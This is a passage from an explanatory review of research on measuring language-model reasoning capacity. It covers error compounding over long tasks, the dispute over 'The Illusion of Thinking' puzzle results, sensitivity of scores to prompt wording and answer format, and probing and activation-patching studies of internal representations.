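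When all the earlier replies were correct, the models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length had some effect. The more errors the earlier replies contained, the less accurate the models became. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text tends to follow errors with more errors. Much larger models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier replies were correct, but still got worse when those replies contained errors.

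A chance mistake early in a run can make later mistakes more likely and so shorten the run, which breaks the assumption that errors are independent. The number of turns a model completes before failing therefore depends partly on the text it reads. Removing all but the most recent turns from that text let Gemma 3 12B continue for longer, with the same weights and the same sums. Qwen3's reasoning models did not deteriorate even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning made them less likely to continue a pattern of errors, or because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the text.

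Sinha and colleagues also split execution into parts. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or add two numbers. When they were given each number and had to add it to a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when they also had to look the number up. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is managing the total alongside the lookup. But the previous total is in the model's last reply, so the model does not have to remember it. The harder part may be doing the lookup and then the addition within one forward pass.

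In another experiment, the models received many words at once and had to return only the final total. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words with 80 per cent accuracy. With reasoning, the limits for leading models of 2025 were far higher:

| Model | Words added with at least 80 per cent accuracy | Slips that would give this limit at a constant error rate |
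|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in about 9,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in about 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in about 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in about 540 |

The last column assumes that the models add one number at a time. They may instead add the numbers in groups, cancel opposites or check their work, which would make the tester's count of steps wrong. Even the limit of six words does not come from the architecture alone, because a fixed number of layers can add a long list in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore tried a task that probably has no such parallel solution, multiplying a series of two-by-two matrices (tables of numbers). Without written reasoning, no model could multiply even two. But multiplying two matrices takes eight multiplications and four additions, so this failure provides little evidence about how many dependent steps a model can take.

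### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (June 2025) claimed to have found a limit on reasoning that more written thought could not overcome. They tested models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves.

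Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did better than ordinary models on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond some size, both kinds scored almost zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of an inherent limit on how far reasoning could scale.

A sudden collapse is what the independence baseline predicts for this puzzle, because every extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves:

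| Disks | Moves | Chance of success at 99% per move | Chance of success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | less than 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | less than 0.01% | 2% |

A model that knows the correct procedure but gets one move in a hundred wrong would collapse between five and eight disks. This weakens the inference, made in later work, that a sudden collapse indicates pattern matching. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again reported abrupt collapses. They had expected genuine reasoning to decline gradually and pattern matching to fail suddenly. But their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, which is the one used for this table, predicts a sudden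 failure in both cases.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected that the experiment confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. At about ten tokens per move, a complete solution for 13 disks would not fit in the 64,000 tokens that the models could write. Some outputs stopped early with a statement that the answer would otherwise be too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models succeeded with very high accuracy, though he ran only a few trials. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have memorized the program. Either way, asking for a program tests knowledge of the method separately from the ability to carry it out.

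The token limit cannot explain most of the collapse. Solving the puzzle with nine disks takes about 5,000 tokens, and most models had already failed with fewer disks. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models misjudged how much they could write. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointed to where the errors occurred. The first illegal or wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten. A model that had only cut its answer short would have made correct moves until it stopped.

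A constant rate of slips doesn't fit all the results either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with 12. Yet the shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the entire solution for ten, because the ten smallest disks have to go to the same peg first. If Claude was following the shortest solution with 12 disks, it failed at a move it had made correctly with ten. The larger puzzle must have changed how Claude worked, perhaps by leading it to abbreviate its reasoning.

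Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution algorithm in the prompt. The models still collapsed at about the same point, both in the Tower of Hanoi and in a less familiar puzzle about swapping checkers. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as further evidence of limited reasoning. Sinha and colleagues argued instead that the models already knew the plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, and went wrong in executing it. This explanation fits the Tower of Hanoi result better, because giving a model a plan it already has should make no difference.

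Later experiments tested the objection about output length. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also concluded that the number of tokens was not the main constraint.

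*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that split the task much further. It solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by giving each move to a separate run of a model. Several runs voted on every move until one answer was far enough ahead, and the system discarded replies that looked unreliable. Without this correction, a model would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves to have a 50% chance of finishing. The result shows that a model can supply every move when something else divides the work and filters out errors, but it doesn't establish how many moves a model can make unaided.

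The other main objection concerned River Crossing, in which actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted these cases as failures. They removed the unsolvable cases from the revised version and replied that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

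Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of the puzzle. It reliably solved the version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 moves, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large version is easy because two pairs can cross and one pair can return, repeatedly, keeping every pair together. The small version has no such routine and allows few correct sequences. So the number of moves is a poor measure of the load, and Shojaee and colleagues also warn against comparing different puzzles by their length.

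Newer models also do better on at least one of the original puzzles. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro succeed on problems from Blocks World, where the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. Even an older model's limit on this puzzle depended heavily on how the software chose each token. Shojaee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at four blocks when the software always chose the most probable next token, but not until 30 blocks when it sampled from the likely tokens.

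## Varying the prompt and the way the answer is read

The wording of a question can affect a model's score as much as how the software chooses each token. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) asked text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, which of two words rhymed with a third. It scored 8 per cent when a comma came before the two words and 85 per cent when a colon did. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent, so ignorance of rhymes alone can't explain the lower score. The comma may have led the model to reply in a form that the scoring program did not accept.

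A test with one prompt tries only one of many ways to ask for the same work. To get a result that does not depend on the prompt, researchers can read the model's probabilities without asking it anything, average its scores over many wordings, or take its score under the best wording they can find. The average describes how the model does under a typical wording, while the score under the best wording comes closer to the model's capacity.

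### Reading probabilities instead of answers

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) gave models the words "The archer released the" and compared the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" as the next word. They also asked the models which of the two words was more likely to come next. To answer, a model has to interpret the question, connect the two options to the sentence and report which one it already gives a higher probability.

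They tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families on predicting words, judging plausibility and recognising grammatical sentences. Reading a model's probabilities nearly always gave scores at least as high as asking it. Two GPT-3.5 models were among the exceptions because they did relatively well on questions like the one about the archer. The less a question resembled predicting the next word, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities.

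Reading a model's probabilities and prompting it for an answer use the same weights and layers, so a model that fails only when prompted has the depth to answer the question. Hu and Levy propose treating the probabilities as a model's competence and its replies to prompts as its performance.

Some reasoning problems also work without a question. Hu and Frank's *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* uses number puzzles in which the model continues a pattern. In one, the first row is 593, 892, 197, the second is 847, 143, 542, and the third begins 122, 527. The missing number is 823, because the middle digit stays the same along a row and every row uses the same three first digits and the same three last digits. The tester multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each possible answer and checks whether the correct answer has the highest product.

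However, choosing the best of a few listed answers is easier than finding the answer. In another of their problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but many people first think of $3. Small models slightly preferred the correct answers to such problems over the intuitive ones, but gave much more probability to other answers. A tester who compared only those two options would credit the models with solving problems they would have got wrong if they had to produce the answer themselves.

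Many testers cannot read the probabilities. In 2023, OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probability of any chosen token in one of its GPT-3.5 models. Hu and Frank's method needs these probabilities, so they excluded models available only through a company's interface. A tester can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers, but 100 attempts give a standard error of up to five percentage points and provide almost no information about answers the model rarely gives.

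### Extra demands and smaller models

Hu and Frank use the term "task demand" for a challenge unrelated to the ability under test. Turning a sum into a story problem adds a task demand without changing the arithmetic, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder. Someone measuring capacity wants to raise the difficulty of the ability under test while keeping task demands low.

They tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In two kinds of problem, they compared writing an answer with choosing between options. In two others, they compared answering a question about a text with the probabilities the model gave to the text itself. The more demanding method usually gave lower scores, and the gap was generally larger for smaller models. This relation was statistically significant for number puzzles, word prediction and grammar, but not for trick questions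 such as the one about the coat. The gap also changed little with size in the Pythia model family.

The gap between a model's scores when it chooses an answer and when it writes one distorts comparisons between model sizes. Suppose a large model scores 90 per cent when choosing and 80 per cent when writing, while a small model scores 70 and 30. The difference between the models grows from 20 points to 50 only because the answer format changed. On a task ladder, the small model could seem to fail at a much lower load than it can handle.

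Guessing may explain part of Hu and Frank's result. A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right, but almost none when it has to write the answer. Multiple choice therefore helps weak models most, and Hu and Frank calculated the gap between the two formats from accuracy without subtracting lucky guesses. Their word-prediction test avoids this problem because both methods measure the probability of a single correct word, with no options to choose from. The gap between those methods was still larger for smaller models, and it narrowed as one model, OLMo 7B, trained. The probabilities OLMo gave when continuing a text soon levelled off, while those it gave when asked for the next word kept improving.

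Answer format still affects scores in recent tests. *EduArt* (2026), which tests models on art history, reports that models scoring above 94 per cent on multiple-choice questions can score below 25 per cent when they have to complete a text. Some of that difference comes from guessing, and the questions in the two formats may not be equally hard.

### How much format and wording change scores

The largest effects come from older models. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) changed only features such as colons, spaces, capital letters and the numbering of options, and tested ten formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between a model's scores with its best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 over 320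 formats. Most of these scores came from comparing the probabilities of the valid answers, so reading probabilities does not by itself remove the effect of the prompt.

A good prompt for one model may be a bad one for another. When Mizrahi and colleagues changed "excludes" to "lacks" in instructions to write a word without a certain letter, Flan-T5-large's accuracy fell by an average of 28 points, while the larger Flan-T5-XL's rose by 46. Larger models were also not reliably less sensitive to the prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model varied slightly more between prompts than the seven-billion-parameter one.

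Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute much of this variation to scoring. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, they first scored Gemma 2 9B by comparing the probabilities it gave to the options. Its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they instead let it write a reply and had a second model, given the correct answer, judge whether the reply matched, the standard deviation fell to half a point. This is probably in part because a model about to write "The correct option is B" gives most of its probability to "The", and the small probabilities left for the letters don't reliably show which option it would choose.

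The two methods may also allow different amounts of computation. For one benchmark, Hua and colleagues told the judge to ignore explanations, which suggests that some replies contained them. A model that explains before it answers can use the explanation to reason, so in a no-CoT test, ignoring explanations works only for replies that begin with the answer.

A model's average score can stay steady across templates even when its results on individual questions change. Annotators read Gemma 2's replies to 50 GPQA Diamond questions under all 12 templates. The model was always right or always wrong on only 52 per cent of the questions.

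Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They made several changes of each kind and recorded the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, under the worst one:

| Model | Typos, split words or extra spaces | Symbols around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
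| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Apart from GPT-5, these models scored almost as well when GPT-4o reworded the questions. Typos lowered all their scores, but a misspelt word also breaks into unfamiliar tokens, so the drop may come from the extra work of processing them, as with the respelled languages. Each figure also reflects the worst of several changes, so it is somewhat larger than the effect of a typical change. The differences between models were small enough that a single change altered their ranking in 63 per cent of cases.

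Results from still newer models also depend on the prompt's wording, at least outside reasoning tasks. In *AlienBench* (2026), which scores how novel a model's ideas are, Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings. Each of those five averages comes from only ten replies, so some of the spread is due to chance.

### Splitting the variance

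Testers can calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from the models, the wordings, the questions (items) and their interactions. An interaction occurs when, for example, a wording harms one model more than another. In this invented table, three models answer a short and a long question many times under two wordings, and the numbers are percentages of correct answers:

| Invented model | Wording 1, short question | Wording 1, long question | Wording 2, short question | Wording 2, long question |
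|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 95 | 75 | 75 | 55 |

For A and B alone, the overall average is 60. A averages 80 and B averages 40, each 20 points from the overall average, so the models contribute 20² = 400 to the variance. The short question averages 70 and the long one 50, so the questions contribute 10² = 100. The two wordings average 65 and 55, so they contribute 5² = 25.

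The interaction is the difference between an actual average and the one predicted by adding these effects. B is 20 points below the overall average of 60 and wording 1 is five points above it, so the predicted average for B with wording 1 is 60 − 20 + 5 = 45. The actual average is 50. Every combination of model and wording differs from its predicted average by five points, which contributes another 25 and brings the total to 550.

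The same calculation for A and C gives very different shares:

| Source of variance (invented data) | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 73% | 4% |
| Question | 18% | 64% |
| Wording | 4.5% | 16% |
| Model and wording together | 4.5% | 16% |

B and C each lose 20 points when the wording changes, so they are equally sensitive to it. The share due to the model is large in the first comparison only because B is much weaker than A. The share due to the model in Dai and Fan's counting results likewise depended on which models were compared.

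A large model share therefore shows that the models differ consistently, but not that any of them has a stable capacity. Small shares for wording and for its interactions with models and questions would be better evidence of a stable capacity. On a task ladder, a stable limit should also produce a large question share, because the model would succeed below some load and fail above it under every wording. Testers can avoid the dependence on other models by reporting how many steps or items each model's limit moves when the wording changes.

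The choice of wordings affects the shares of variance as much as the choice of models. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested three models with four prompts on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Together, the prompt effects made up only 2.7 per cent of the variance of the estimated average score. A fifth prompt did not tell the models to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many of their replies. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt share to 70 per cent. Messing left this prompt out because it did not ask for the same kind of answer as the others.

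These estimates also need enough models and repeated runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that a tester who runs each combination once cannot separate an interaction from random variation. The variance between models is uncertain when there are few of them, since three models, for example, provide only two independent differences.

Romanou and colleagues report that changes to the prompt explain up to half of a model's variance. They treat this as an upper limit because they ran each combination once, so some answers might have changed even with the same prompt. The share can reach one half even when most answers never change. Suppose a model always gets the same 80 per cent of the questions right and gets the rest right under half the wordings. Its accuracy is 90 per cent, so the total variance of its right and wrong answers is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The unstable questions contribute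 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 56 per cent of the total.

### The average wording and the best one

A single lucky prompt has little effect on an average over wordings, but the average can greatly understate capacity. On Mizrahi and colleagues' rhyming task, Falcon 7B and Vicuna 13B both scored 74 per cent with their best instruction, but averaged 17 and 15 per cent respectively over all the instructions. These models could often do the task, but most instructions failed to get them to do it. Adding more unsuitable wordings would lower the averages further without changing the models.

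Taking the best score, by contrast, overstates the model's ability. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, whatever the wording, and a tester tries 20 wordings, each on 100 fresh questions. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of five points. Messing calculates the expected inflation by multiplying this deviation by the expected highest of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution, where *K* is the number of attempts. For 20 attempts the multiplier is about 1.87, so the best wording will score about 59 per cent on average. With 240 wordings, roughly the number that Mizrahi and colleagues had for each task in the set that included rhyming, the best will score about 64 per cent on average.

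They recommend testing the winning prompt on new questions, which removes this bias. Chance could not have produced a gap as large as Falcon's, from 17 to 74 per cent, but it could easily produce the differences of a few points between many current models.

Testing the best prompt on new questions does not show whether it succeeded by giving hints. In the puzzle with five cups, a tester could tell the model to combine the swaps in pairs before looking for the ball. The model would still have to do the work, so a higher score would count towards its capacity. If the prompt also gave the combined result of the first two swaps, the model would have less to work out, and its score should be counted as a result for a smaller load. Worked examples can help by showing a method or by revealing which answers are common.

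Even a carefully checked best prompt gives only a lower bound on capacity, because nobody can try every wording. To save money when testing OpenAI's models, Mizrahi and colleagues tried all their instructions on ten questions, the best 100 on another ten, and only the top ten on the rest. They never retried an instruction that did badly on the first ten questions by chance. Fine-tuning avoids the search for the right wording by training the model on the task itself.

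## Reading capacity from internal activations

A model may compute a result but fail to output it, whatever the prompt. Researchers with access to the model's activations can look for the result there. If they find it, they still have to check whether the model uses it.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model that has read a list of digits has worked out if the number of 7s is odd or even. The researcher runs the model on several thousand lists and saves the activations *h*₁, *h*₂, … from one layer at the last token of each. A linear probe then calculates

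score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*,

and a positive score means "odd". Training adjusts the probe's weights *w* and the constant *b* to fit the known answers, while the language model stays unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on new lists.

A probe may do well because the model worked out the answer, or because the probe worked it out from simpler information in the activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers, as earlier researchers had. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that can learn to label "walk" as a verb by memorising the word, even if the activations contain no information about the word's role in the sentence.

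A probe may also read information that the model never uses. This seems true of the count that Dai and Fan read at the last token of the prompt.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task, which only the probe can learn. They give each word in the vocabulary a random label and use that label wherever the word occurs, so "walk" might always count as a preposition. The language model never learned these labels, so a probe that gets them right has presumably memorised them. They then calculate

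selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scores 97 per cent on the real task and 92 per cent on the control has a selectivity of 5 points. One that scores 96 and 70 per cent has a selectivity of 26 points, so its accuracy is better evidence about the activations. When Hewitt and Liang tested probes on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

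However, control tasks can mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored about 94 per cent on real part-of-speech labels and 74 per cent on random ones. The small gap between these scores made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot contain information about random labels. Each random label depends only on the word, so activations that identify the word also determine its label.

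The control should also account for the shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a chain of thought will work when transplanted. Activations from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

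### Limiting what the probe can work out

An arithmetic problem determines its own answer. In standard information theory, which puts no limit on the reader's computing power, a model's first layer therefore contains the answer before the model starts calculating. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) limits the reader's computing power. Its example is an encrypted message, which contains a lot of information about an opponent's plans but is useless to anyone who can't break the code.

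The definition starts with a set *V* of permitted probes:

usable information = *H*_*V*(*Y*) − *H*_*V*(*Y* | *X*).

Here *Y* is the label and *X* is the activations. The first term is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, that remains for the best probe in *V* when it is not given the activations, and the second is the uncertainty that remains for the best probe when it is given them.

For example, suppose two activations are each 0 or 1 at random, and the label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. No weighted sum of the two predicts the label, so a linear probe gets 0 bits of usable information. A probe with an extra layer can compare the activations and gets the full bit. If the model has already made the comparison and stored the result as a third activation, the linear probe also gets the full bit. Restricting *V* to linear probes therefore prevents the probe from making a comparison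 that the model hasn't made.

However, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that activations can contain a lot of information in a nonlinear form, little of which a restricted probe can use. The model's later layers are also nonlinear, so they may be able to read a result that a linear probe misses.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) explains the measure with a sender, Alice, who wants to transmit the labels to Bob when both already have the activations. The more probability a probe gives to the correct labels, the fewer bits she has to send:

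description length = −Σ log₂ *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*).

In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks, and the probe learns from each block before it helps to encode the next. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels. Each takes one bit to send until the probe has learned the pattern, and 0.152 bits once the probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.9. If the probe needs 100 examples to learn the pattern, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.152 = 237 bits. If it needs 800, the total is 830 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the pattern is much more accessible in the activations used by the first.

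### How far ahead models plan their reasoning

A model might work out its answer before it writes any reasoning, in which case the written steps would not be necessary. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, looked for such early answers with a probe called Tele-Lens. It transforms the activations *H* from one token and one layer as follows:

*H*′ = GeLU(*H* × *A*) × *B*, and prediction = softmax(*H*′ × *L*).

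The matrix *A* compresses the activations to 256 numbers, GeLU transforms them nonlinearly, and *B* expands them again. *L*, the model's own output matrix, turns the result into a probability for every token. Training changes *A* and *B* but not *L*. Variants of the probe predict the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning.

The researchers used 12 tasks. Three call for an explicit procedure:

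- Parity asks whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a list.
- Cycle gives a list of links that form one ring or two, and asks whether two points are on the same ring.
- Subsum asks for the last digit of the largest sum that a subsequence of numbers can have.

Five other tasks cover mathematics and logic, and four cover knowledge and reading. The models were Qwen3-32B and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that the researchers had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. They expected the Qwen2.5 model to reason more decisively, which would give an upper bound on planning.

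On Parity, the probe gave the correct answer a probability between 0.49 and 0.52 until the model had counted the last digit. The probability then jumped to 0.97 for the specially trained model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. On Cycle, the answer became readable only after the model had written out a complete path or ring. The models had not solved these problems in advance, which fits the near-random scores of models that had to answer without written reasoning.

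On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning. The conference version, *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), calls this a "pattern-matching gist". A rule based on this early signal let Qwen3-32B skip the reasoning on 16 per cent of the commonsense questions and 12 per cent of the MMLU questions, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. The rule never skipped the reasoning on Parity.

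But on almost all tasks, the best prediction from early activations was less accurate than the model's answer when it had to respond without reasoning. Early activations therefore understate what the model can work out immediately. A model that is about to write out the steps does not have to finish the calculation first, so a short planning horizon does not show that its capacity is low.

The probe could also predict the length of the reasoning on Parity and Subsum, but longer inputs need longer reasoning on these tasks, so it may have detected only the length of the input rather than a plan. On Cycle, where the length of the reasoning depends on the path between the two points, the predictions were poor. Predictions of upcoming tokens also got worse the further ahead the tokens were. For the specially trained model, the correct token was among the probe's top five predictions more than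 half the time for the next two tokens. The probe could predict further ahead only on tasks with very regular reasoning, such as Parity and Cycle.

Because Tele-Lens is nonlinear, it can do some of the computation itself, which would make the horizon look longer. Its failure on Parity is therefore more convincing than its early successes on other tasks. But it reads one token at a time and could miss a result that the model has spread over several.

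### Changing an activation

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change its activations and check whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy an activation from the first run into the same layer and token position in the second. They can also make a smaller edit, such as removing one component of an activation or swapping it for another.

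When researchers edit a model's activations, a changed answer is informative only if it changes in the way they predicted. Any large disturbance can make a model fail, so they compare the edit with random changes of the same size. They also need to know which step they changed, because replacing everything in the last layer with activations from another prompt may just copy over that prompt's answer. If the answer does not change, the model may not have used the edited information, or it may have used another copy of it.

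### Facts that arrive too late

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) examined how language models answer questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" The models identified the performer, John Lennon, in their early layers and began retrieving his spouse only in later layers. The paper suggests that these later layers may sometimes no longer contain the fact the model needs.

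Suppose a 62-layer model stores the name of Lennon's spouse in layers 15 to 25. If the question names Lennon, the model can look up the answer there. If the model has to identify him first and doesn't finish until layer 30, it has already passed the layers that store the answer.

This limit comes from the trained weights. Storing a second copy of the fact in later layers would remove the limit, and looping the layers could also help.

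Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked at the same kind of question in Anthropic's Claude models. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later. To build it, they measured how small changes in each layer's activations affect the final layer at the same token and later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J* for each layer. For an activation *h*, the lens gives

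word scores = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*)),

where *W* is the model's output matrix and norm is its usual rescaling step. Nobody trains the lens to find a particular answer, so it cannot learn a task the way a probe can.

When Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was not in the prompt or the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the "spider" component with the "ant" component and left the rest of the activation unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

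The component for "ant" might already include some of the component for "6", so Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the animals took effect earlier than exchanging the answers, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth, so the model seems to identify the animal first and then use it to find the number of legs. This supports Biran and colleagues' account of the order of the steps, but it does not test their explanation for failures, because the models could already answer nearly all of these questions.

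The study also shows that only a small part of what a probe reads may affect the model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues built an ordinary probe for each intermediate fact and split it into two parts. A combination of 25 lens words could express the first part, which typically made up 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance. Exchanging this part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Exchanging the much larger remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant lens words constant.

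### What the layers reveal about strategy

The lens can also show which intermediate results a model uses in arithmetic. Working through (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 step by step gives 21, then 42, then 49. In Claude Opus 4.5, 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking about 71 per cent of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79 per cent, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching the activations confirmed this order, so Opus did not simply recall the answer to the whole expression.

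We can't reliably calculate from this how many steps would fit into the model, because it is only one expression and the steps may overlap. All three numbers had already begun to rise in the rankings together in earlier layers.

The lens is less reliable for numbers than for some other concepts. Swapping one country for another changed the answer as predicted in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping one number word for another never did so at normal strength. The model may calculate with small numbers in a form that the lens does not capture. A list of numbers in the expected order is therefore good evidence of intermediate results, but it does not show how the model added or multiplied them.

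The researchers also removed the ten most active lens words at each token across a range of layers. At the strongest setting, this almost eliminated correct answers to two-step questions but hardly affected sentiment classification. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning. Written steps seem to replace some of the intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold internally.

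### How much the shared workspace holds

Gurnee and colleagues compare the contents of the lens to a global workspace, which in neuroscience is a limited-capacity store that makes information available to many brain processes. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the Anthropic study changed partly in response to their questions.

Gurnee and colleagues measured the size of the workspace by approximating each activation with a combination of lens words. They added words until another one improved the approximation less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median was about 25 words. The words together never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, so most of what the model represents lies outside the workspace.

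But several words can belong to one idea. After the model had read only "shark", the lens also listed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". To count separate ideas, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words. At every comma, they checked which words from the list were among the lens's top 25 in at least one middle or late layer.

| Words in the list | How many the lens found |
|---|---|
| Unrelated, over all these layers | about 6 of those read so far |
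| Unrelated, in a single layer | 1 or 2 |
| From one category, over all these layers | nearly all 80 after the first few items |

The number of unrelated words stayed at about six as the list grew, and older words dropped out. The result for related words included many the model had not read yet, so the lens was probably detecting the category. When the category changed, the old words disappeared within a few items.

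The figure of six describes how much the model keeps active at one token while reading a list, and other tokens can hold other ideas. The model could look the words up in the prompt and had no need to keep them active, so six isn't necessarily its memory span. It may be able to keep much more active if a task requires it.

Another experiment comes closer to testing a limit. The model copied a sentence while concentrating on two things at once. Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, appeared at the same token about as often as they would if neither affected the other. A concept and the answer to 3² − 2 rarely appeared together. When one was present, the other was also present only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent in a control. The answer ranked among the lens's top five somewhere in the response in 95 per cent of trials when calculating it was the only extra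 task, but in 72 per cent when the model also had to think about a concept.

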